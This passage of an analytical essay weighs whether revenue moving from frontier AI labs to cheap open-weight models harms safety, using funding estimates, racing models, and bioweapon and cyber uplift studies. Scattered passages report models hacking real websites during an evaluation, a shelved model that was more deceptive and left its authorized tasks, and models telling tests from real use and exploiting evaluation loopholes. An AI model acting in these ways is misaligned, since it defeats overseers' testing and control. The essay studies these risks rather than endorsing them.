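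Staff counts come closer to measuring spending. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson called investment in safety roles a rounding error compared with the money spent on making AI more powerful. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in September, and 5% of them would be 265 people, enough to fill most of such a plane. If Olson's estimate is about right for the leading companies together, well below 5% of their staff work on safety.

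A headcount depends on who counts as a safety employee. Engineers who build filters or monitor accounts might have ordinary engineering titles, and someone with "safety" in their title might mostly prepare products for release. Headcounts also leave out computing power, which costs more than staff. Suppose, for illustration, that safety teams made up 5% of Anthropic's employees in 2025 and accounted for 5% of its staff and other costs, but only 1% of its research computing. They would have cost $145 million plus $41 million for computing, or less than 2% of the company's total spending.

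### Three ways to make a cut

When a lab has to cut spending, how much safety work loses depends on what managers choose to protect. For example, a lab might plan to spend $30 billion, including $1.5 billion on safety, and then have to cut its total spending by $1.5 billion.

If safety gets a fixed 5% of the budget, it loses $75 million. If managers protect it, it loses nothing, and everything else shrinks by a little over 5%. If they cut safety first, they could close all the safety teams and leave the rest of the company untouched. A lab is unlikely to go that far because it would struggle to sell a model without filters or protection from hijacking. But it could keep the safety work that customers notice and drop long-term alignment research, which might not help sales for years.

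Anthropic has reasons to protect its safety work. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. Anthropic also warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values, so cutting safety first could also lead researchers on other teams to leave.

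None of this sets a minimum safety budget. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Directors can balance two interests in many ways, and if their company owes hundreds of billions of dollars for chips, they may give shareholders' interests more weight in a bad year.

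A protected safety budget also weakens the case for customers staying with a lab. If safety teams get what they need whatever the lab earns, gaining or losing customers doesn't change their funding. Extra revenue pays for more safety work only if managers let the safety budget grow with it.

OpenAI once came close to promising a share of its resources to safety work. In July 2023, it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly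 turned down its requests.

OpenAI broke this promise while its revenue was growing quickly, so lost customers weren't the reason. If managers refused the team chips because ChatGPT needed them, having more customers made the shortage worse. The pledge also covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2% of it.

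### A calculation with assumed numbers

Suppose that cheap models reduce a lab's annual revenue by $5 billion, that the lab cuts spending by 30% of that loss, and that 5% of the cut comes from safety work. All three numbers are assumptions.

$5 billion × 30% × 5% = $75 million a year

The 30% is meant to describe a lab with large reserves that expects the loss to last. The $1.5 billion cut includes chips the lab no longer needs. If those chips account for $1 billion, the $75 million cut from safety is 15% of the remaining $500 million, so a 5% safety share may already assume that managers treat safety rather badly.

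The result changes in proportion to each number.

| Pass-through | Safety share of the cut | Safety work lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, because reserves cover most of the loss | 5% | $12.5 million |
| 30% | 0%, because managers protect safety | $0 |
| 30% | 1% | $15 million |
| 30% | 5% | $75 million |
| 30% | 15%, because managers cut safety early | $225 million |
| 200%, because investors also withdraw | 5% | $500 million |

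If a safety researcher costs $750,000 a year including computing power, $75 million would pay for 100 of them. Losing them would be serious for a field that may have only a few hundred people. But $75 million is 0.3% of revenue for a lab that still earns $25 billion, and its managers could restore the money without anyone outside noticing. Whether the lab loses the researchers therefore depends much more on its managers' priorities than on whether it can afford them.

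A single customer funds very little safety work. On the same assumptions, a company that takes $1 million of annual business away from the lab reduces the lab's safety work by $15,000 a year. If the company saved 90% by moving to a cheaper model, it could offset this by donating less than 2% of its savings to equally useful work.

### Whether outside funders would fill the gap

A $75 million loss is large compared with the grant programs that have paid for safety research outside the labs. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched that July, began with £15 million, or about $20 million. The British government had earlier given £100 million to the taskforce that became UK AISI. These are individual programs from before 2026 and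 don't add up to total funding, but programs of this size would have to grow a great deal to replace $75 million every year.

Even with enough money, a foundation can't easily pay for tests on a model that Anthropic hasn't released, or for the staff who monitor Anthropic's user accounts for criminals, though it can fund a university project on how models form goals. Funders also may not know there is a gap to fill, since a lab doesn't announce the researchers it would have hired.

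Suppose that $50 million of the lost work needs access to the lab's own systems, and outsiders replace 10% of it. The other $25 million is research that people could do anywhere, and outsiders replace 60% of that. They would replace $20 million in total, leaving a loss of $55 million, or 73% of the original $75 million.

Anthropic's share sale could make outside funding much larger. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the company's seven founders plan to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. These pledges aren't specifically for AI safety, but if 1% of the money went to safety over ten years, it would provide $112 million a year, more than the assumed loss. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. It says possible uses include large donations to nonprofits, payments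 to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI, so the fund may do little for safety research.

This money also depends on Anthropic's customers. If investors expected $5 billion less revenue a year and still valued Anthropic at 22 times revenue, its value would fall by about $110 billion, or 7%, and the founders' pledge would shrink by about $8 billion. Safety research would lose about $8 million a year if the founders gave it 1% of their pledge over ten years, and about $80 million a year if they gave it 10%. The larger loss would slightly exceed the assumed cut in Anthropic's own safety work.

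## Whether that revenue makes AI safer on balance

A lab that loses revenue may cut work that makes its models more capable as well as safety work, and more capable models can do more damage. A lab that loses $5 billion in sales and cuts $75 million of safety work could leave the world safer if its other cuts slow down something dangerous enough. In the formula for funding-layer harm, K includes the effects of these other cuts.

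Suppose a lab spends an extra $100, with $5 going to safety, $45 to more capable models, and $50 to serving customers, and that serving customers doesn't affect risk. Overall risk stays the same if each safety dollar removes nine times as much risk as each capability dollar adds. Whether the extra spending makes AI safer on balance also depends heavily on what rivals do.

| Assumption about rivals | Capability spending that adds risk | Risk a safety dollar must remove, relative to what a capability dollar adds |
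|---|---|---|
| Their progress doesn't depend on the lab | $45 | 9 times |
| They would have made 90% of the lab's advances anyway, just as soon | $4.50 | 0.9 times |
| They respond to each capability dollar by spending another 50 cents | $67.50 | 13.5 times |

These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute over whether labs' revenue is good for the world is about which row is closest to the truth. People who work at the labs tend to believe something like the second row, and their critics something like the third.

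### The labs' case for being at the frontier

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on them. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can deceive its overseers learns little from a model too weak to try. Training such models costs billions, so a lab needs customers or very patient investors to do this research.

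Open-weight models have weakened this argument. They trail the best closed models by roughly half a year, so a university can now study abilities that only the labs had last spring. But outsiders still can't study the newest systems, some of which the labs never release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a "Model 2" that Anthropic uses only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

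Labs also publish safety methods that other developers, such as DeepSeek, can use for free. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described how to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Anthropic showed how a model could do much of the rating itself by following written principles. But the first method also turned a raw text predictor into ChatGPT, which started the commercial race. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether that research lowered risk.

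The labs don't publish everything. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster. This precaution is sensible in a race, but it keeps outsiders from checking METR's conclusions.

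Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the most weight on influence over the industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his October 2026 reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in which he calls the strategy a "race to the top". He argues that a company that builds AI responsibly raises standards across the industry, and does so far more effectively if it is at the frontier. He also lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, including backing SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans, and filtering biology requests aggressively.

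Another example was Anthropic's clash with the US military. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in February, after Amodei refused to remove safeguards from its model. A lab that is losing customers may find it harder to refuse one as large as the Pentagon than a lab with plenty of others would. The formula leaves out this effect because no safety budget changes.

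The evidence is less clear on whether other companies follow a good example. Z.ai published a risk framework in November, as many American labs had done before it. However, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described companies moving in the other direction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

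Influence over law can also help or hurt safety. Anthropic helped pass SB 53, but it later circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state rules. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. If more revenue gives Anthropic more influence in Congress, the value of that influence depends on which bills Anthropic supports.

### The critics' case

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first," and concluded that the company "is not a safe AI company." According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the center accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments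 to pause, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and presenting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to investors as a core advantage.

The signatories include Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Nobel economist Oliver Hart, and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. They also include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably don't object to racing. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading and still disagree about whether its revenue makes the world safer.

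The statement is also compatible with Anthropic being safer than its competitors. The statement's introduction describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing, and singles out Anthropic for trading on a reputation for safety. Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which ranked Anthropic first among nine companies in its index in July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI safety index* gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, a C+. The ranking is what a customer choosing between Claude and DeepSeek needs, but a voter deciding whether to restrict the whole industry may care more that the best grade was a C+.

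Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence for the critics than the list of signatories. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Calvin had pointed to $500 billion in computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and said that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. They are, but a frontier lab's ordinary business is making AI more capable, and research that speeds up later research may add more risk per dollar than is assumed in the table.

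In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company wants to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially," so that AI companies compete on safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Adler's acquaintances may not be representative, but his remark shows how far opinion has moved in a field that used to consider Anthropic an ally.

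Even if the critics are right about the average dollar, a modest loss of revenue might not slow the race. Anthropic can leave safety posts unfilled more easily than it can get out of its computing contracts, so it might keep training models at nearly the same pace with fewer people checking them. But a loss large enough to prevent the next round of computing contracts could slow capability work a lot, and K might then be negative.

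The effect also depends on which labs lose the money. If customers leave Anthropic for OpenAI, Anthropic may slow down while OpenAI speeds up, and AI as a whole advances about as fast as before. If they leave both companies for cheap open-weight models, both have less to spend on the next advance. The 2026 shift was at least partly toward open-weight models, so the critics' argument is more relevant to it than to ordinary competition between labs.

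### What METR found about Anthropic's models

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It concluded that the risk from the models it had in mid-July, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

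This review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. The company's own argument also relies on the models' weaknesses. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

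The review is weak evidence that safety spending has achieved little, because a model that can't carry out a dangerous plan will be fairly safe whether or not its training worked. Its safety is also little evidence of how well the training would hold up in a stronger model. The same research can be worth much more later. To use invented numbers, if there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe and a 10% chance that it would do so if it could, the risk is 0.1%. Safety research that halves the second number removes 0.05 percentage points of risk. For a later model with a 50% chance of being capable enough, the same research removes 2.5 points, or 50 times as much.

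The example also supports the critics, because the rise in capability increases the risk from 0.1% to 5% and the research lowers it only to 2.5%. If the lab's revenue paid for both, the world is worse off than if the lab had done neither, unless another developer would have built the stronger model anyway. METR's finding makes safety research look more valuable and capability spending look more dangerous, so it doesn't settle whether K is positive or negative.

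The buffer that METR described may be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR received much fuller access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Some weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work don't seem to result from a tight budget. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A company with more than $100 billion on hand could have paid for that review earlier, so neither more revenue nor slightly less would have changed what happened.

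### What two economic models predict

Economists and philosophers have modeled the incentives behind safety work, and their results depend on whether caution slows a developer down or makes its product more attractive.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI is safe if the team wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of ability minus *s* wins. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

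Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without losing the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

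In this model, revenue makes AI safer if it widens the leader's lead, and less safe if it moves from the leader to a close second. If cheap models took revenue equally from Anthropic and OpenAI and left the gap between them unchanged, the risk would stay the same unless a cheaper developer came close enough to threaten the leader. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams, or giving teams more information about each other's abilities, can increase the danger.

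The model doesn't include a safety budget. A team becomes safer only by going slower, so a richer lab can't buy safety without giving up speed. The arrival date of the first powerful AI also has no effect in the model, which leaves out the critics' worry that revenue brings the danger closer and the labs' hope that research done in the meantime will reduce it. The model is most useful for understanding why a lab with a narrow lead might release something too early.

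*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models more ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice. In the paper's setup, one AI provider sells its model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and chooses how much to sell.

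Competition between the firms generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. Part of the profit it gains is profit they lose, so the firms would earn more in total if they all spent less. But stronger competition can reduce total safety investment, because it lowers the profits that make the investment worthwhile.

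In the main version of the economic model, the provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer product. It may still invest too little in safety, because the firms that use its AI keep part of the benefit. Each improvement helps all of those firms, so the provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers. This supports the funding argument even for labs whose budgets aren't tight. A lab that loses customers may spend less on safety because each improvement earns less.

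Tsoy's equations also imply that customers will sometimes replace the safety training a provider cuts. As long as customers do any safety training, they add just enough to reach a fixed total. If that total is 100 units and the provider supplies 60, customers supply 40. If the provider cuts its contribution to 30, they supply 70. A cut reduces the total only if the provider was already supplying so much that customers had stopped doing their own safety training. So for ordinary accidents, N in the funding formula (the fraction of lost safety work that nobody replaces) could be zero.

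The firms make up the difference because accidents cost them money. A travel agency has no such reason to pay for research on whether a future model might escape human control, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. The main model also has only one provider, so firms can't leave for a cheaper one, and the model can't predict what happens when DeepSeek undercuts Anthropic. It suggests, though, that safety work customers value would decline less than work that benefits everyone.

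### Two decisions that budgets don't explain

A lab can take more or less risk without changing its safety budget, and two decisions in 2026 may have mattered more than $75 million of research.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic had always worried too much about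 future catastrophes and too little about harm from today's chatbots.

Competition probably contributed to this decision, but price competition probably contributed little. If Anthropic had paused, OpenAI and Google could have overtaken it quickly, but the cheap models were still well behind. Chinese models first took a steady 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter that same month, which is late to have shaped a policy that must have taken some time to write. Anthropic wasn't short of money either. SAN reports that its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May.

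Cheap models could make it harder to restore the commitment, though. A lab can charge several times as much as Z.ai partly because its models are half a year ahead. A six-month pause would now erase most of that lead, and many of its customers could leave for an equally good and far cheaper model.

OpenAI made the opposite kind of decision in September, when it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

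OpenAI was then in a price war, and a strong new high-priced model would have been welcome. Price competition evidently didn't force it to release the model. It might even have encouraged restraint, since businesses that pay extra for a leading model expect it to follow instructions. But OpenAI's agents had also caused several embarrassing incidents that summer, including the breach of Hugging Face, and these seem a simpler explanation for the delay. The delay was short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

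OpenAI, which had broken its promise of computing power for safety research, held back a model that failed its tests, while Anthropic, which had the best overall safety grade, gave up a promise to pause. Two decisions can't show how labs generally behave under pressure, but in these cases a lab's record on spending was a poor guide to its conduct. A customer who pays a lab extra for safety therefore can't be sure of getting either more research or more caution.

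### Where the customers' money goes instead

The money customers pay after they switch could also add to risk if it helps less careful developers build stronger models. Much of it never reaches those developers, because some customers, such as Lindy, pay a hosting company and others, such as Airbnb, run the models themselves. But a developer that publishes its weights can still earn money from its own service, licenses or support.

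Suppose customers move $5 billion of business away from the labs and their bills fall by 90%, as Lindy's did on the work it moved. The new providers would receive $500 million. If 30% of this went to the developers' own services, the developers would take in $150 million. If they kept 40% after paying for computing, they would have $60 million for research and everything else. If customers instead saved 60%, the low end of OpenRouter's estimate, the developers would have $240 million. Both sums are small compared with the $1.5 billion the lab cut from its own spending in the earlier example.

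Even $60 million could help a startup such as Moonshot or Z.ai pay for a stronger release. It would matter less to Alibaba, which has large businesses outside AI, or to DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Popularity may be worth more than the payments, because a developer whose model runs inside Airbnb and Cursor can show investors that American companies rely on its work, even if they have never paid it. The customer shift could therefore speed up the cheaper developers more than their sales alone would, but nobody has measured by how much.

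Some of the money could also pay for safety work, and a developer that has done little of it probably has cheap improvements left to make. DeepSeek scored 0.47 on the Future of Life Institute's index and received an F. xAI and the French developer Mistral also received Fs, so the problem isn't limited to China, and two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, avoided a failing grade. The index relies on public data and what companies choose to disclose, so a secretive company may score worse than it deserves.

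Tsoy's model, which assumes that safety training reduces the cost of accidents quickly at first and slowly after that, helps estimate how large this effect could be. If the cost is 100 divided by the units of training, for example, going from 10 units to 20 reduces it by 5, while going from 100 to 110 reduces it by only 0.09. The same 10 units therefore achieve about 55 times as much at the developer that started with less. At that ratio, if the cheaper developers spent 1% of their $60 million on safety, that $600,000 would do as much good as $33 million at the leading lab, a bit less than half of the $75 million lost there.

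This comparison favors the cheaper developers because it applies a formula for ordinary accidents to all safety work and assumes that they would spend the money on safety at all. Improvements trained into an open-weight model reach every host that runs it, but anyone with the weights can remove them. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models unfairly, because businesses that use them can build the safety controls they need. A bank that saves millions by leaving Claude can afford those controls and has good reason to pay for them, since they protect its own customers, but it has much less reason to pay for research that would protect everyone else.

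## Which harm is larger, and whether either could be catastrophic

A lab can count the harmful requests it blocks and estimate what it spends on safety research, but the two numbers can't be compared directly because neither measures how much harm was prevented. Blocking one request from a biologist who wants to start an epidemic could matter more than blocking a million requests for scam messages. Similarly, a million dollars might pay for a filter that criminals get around within a week or for a discovery that makes every developer's models safer.

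Either harm could change the yearly probability of a catastrophe, so the two can be compared by how much they change it. H in the usage formula is then the chance that an attempt that gets through causes a catastrophe, and K in the funding formula is how much a dollar of safety work lowers the yearly probability. These numbers are small, so chances per million are easier to read than percentages. A risk of 1% a year is 10,000 per million.

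A year of lost research might raise the risk in several later years, and all of those increases count. The unit also gives an epidemic that kills 100,000 people the same weight as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Someone who considers the loss of control a thousand times worse can multiply its probability by a thousand, which would make alignment research look far more valuable.

### Biological weapons

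How much AI helps beginners seems to depend on whether they work at a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with little biology experience who could use the leading models of mid-2025 with similar people who had only the internet, allowing up to 13 hours for hard problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so the safeguard gap for questions like these must have been small at the time. The gap has probably grown since. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they couldn't rule out, through testing, that the models would help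 novices make biological weapons.

The help mostly disappeared in physical lab work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models ran without their safety classifiers, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

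Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chats and found that the models had often given bad advice. Many people had attributed the result to beginners' lack of hands-on skills that text can't teach, but the bad advice also helps explain it. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today could well find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, since the simplest route to misuse needs only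 basic lab skills.

There is less evidence on the cheap models themselves. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Kimi K3 or an early version of Beam. Reflection concluded that neither model gave the novices material help, but the trial had too few participants for statistical significance, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

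Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, converted results like these into a yearly probability. His model covers individuals and groups of up to five ("lone wolves") who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try and by the chance that a release spreads. He put the risk without further AI help at 0.15% a year. He estimated that it would rise to 1.0%, an increase of 8,500 per million, if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza and also helped attackers plan. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% without further AI help and 0.6% with it.

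Forecasts of this kind may run high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025. Yet a later panel, surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, still gave a median of 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after learning the results of the laboratory trial. The panels and definitions differed, but forecasters evidently didn't raise their estimates fivefold after AI matched the virologists. The later panel said it would raise its estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely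 to succeed.

A small number of trained people account for much of this risk. In Righetti's baseline, about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology together have a 0.35% yearly chance of producing an attack. The other 220 million or so people in the model have a combined chance of about 0.15%. Per person, the trained biologists are more than 3,000 times as dangerous, even though Righetti expects only 0.3 in a million of them to try each year, or about one person worldwide every 22 years. Anthropic's own cases are consistent with this. All five of the worrying biology cases in its September report involved scientists, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?* (2026). Stopping one such scientist could prevent more risk than refusing a million curious novices, so the total traffic that moves to cheap endpoints is a very poor measure of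 the danger.

### Large cyberattacks

AI seems to help cyberattackers at every skill level. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models that combine the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each attack does. In seven of them, the AI available at the time raised the total risk. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. The researchers advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

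Cheap models have improved a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. An attacker who reads such a fix can work out the flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the fix yet. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

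One working attack can be used against everyone who hasn't updated their software, and one person can write a program that spreads by itself. For catastrophic risk, the number of criminals with access to a model therefore matters less than whether any of them is able and willing to carry out a very large attack. Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skill attackers who work in bulk to state-level operators. Thousands of extra attacks from the bottom tier could cost businesses a great deal of money but add almost nothing to the risk of mass deaths.

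To kill thousands of people, an attacker would probably have to disable hospitals, water or power across a large area and keep them down while engineers worked on repairs. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts on a simulated company network without defenders falls far short of that. State hacking groups are the most likely to manage such an attack, and they can run open-weight models on their own machines regardless of what ordinary customers do. The customer shift could matter more for a skilled criminal gang that would have stayed with Claude and been caught there, but whose usual programming tool now runs on a cheaper model. None of these results gives a yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, so the comparison with funding has to use numbers from biology.

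### Loss of control

A very capable AI system could pursue aims its developers didn't intend, and people might be unable to stop it, even if no user is malicious. A few fraudsters moving from Claude to DeepSeek, or even a large increase in scam messages, has practically no effect on this risk.

However, even customers who mean no harm could add to the risk if an open-weight model became capable enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. Each company that gave it broad access and monitored it poorly would be another chance for something to go wrong. But cheap models trail the leading ones, so the first system this capable will probably be inside one of the big labs, possibly before any customer can use it. Whether people keep control of that system depends more on how well its developers understand it than on who buys older models.

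Safety spending is a poor measure of that understanding. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Another $75 million spent on tests that models recognize might achieve very little, while a test they couldn't recognize might be worth many times its cost, and every developer could use it.

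Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers have a 2.5% chance of finding such a method in a year, and that the method would cut a 1% risk of losing control in some later year by a tenth. Their work that year would then reduce the risk by an expected 2.5% × 0.1%, or 25 in a million. In 39 years out of 40, they wouldn't find the method, so losing them would do no harm. If a few of them are much more likely than the rest to find it, the effect of a budget cut depends mostly on whether those few leave.

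### When anyone can download a dangerous ability

For both biology and cyberattacks, when a dangerous ability becomes downloadable matters more than market share. Until then, only the labs that developed the ability have it, so an attacker who leaves Claude for a cheaper model loses access to it, and the risk from that ability falls. Once the weights of a model with the ability are public, anyone who looks for it can get it, whether cheap models have 5% of the market or 80%. The shift to cheap models then adds misuse only by people who wouldn't have looked for the ability but ended up using the model because of their employer, an app or their budget. Anterola and colleagues' equation for expected harm includes a term for how a developer releases a model, while market share could enter only through the number of attacks.

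Estimates of how long the labs keep an ability to themselves range from four to ten months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on a measure that combines many tests. For cyber abilities, UK AISI and Epoch AI estimate a gap of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on tests with private ones. The longer estimate may be more reliable, since developers can train on public questions. None of these figures is specific to biology.

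Open models can catch up quickly on a particular ability. In mid-2026, MLex reported that Andrew Strait of the UK institute expected open models to match the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos within months. By August, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, which Anthropic staff described as about as good as Mythos at building complete exploits.

A six-month lag gives defenders time to patch software, screen DNA orders and stockpile treatments. On Righetti's figures, each month that effective safeguards kept people from using AI to make viruses would reduce the risk of an epidemic by up to about 700 in a million, and each day by up to 23 in a million. The real reductions would be smaller, because some attackers would get past the safeguards. But if customers' money and attention helped the cheaper developers build AI that can help make viruses even one day sooner, the added risk could be about as large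 as everything else in this comparison. Nobody has measured whether a $5 billion shift in spending would speed those developers up by a day, a month or not at all.

Getting customers back doesn't restore the labs' protection against misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year, but it fell to 0.4% if governments required the leading models to stay closed, developers guarded against jailbreaks, and companies that sell DNA had to screen customers and orders. If the weights of such a model were already public, a bank's return to Anthropic wouldn't make them private again. DNA screening would still work against someone using a downloaded model.

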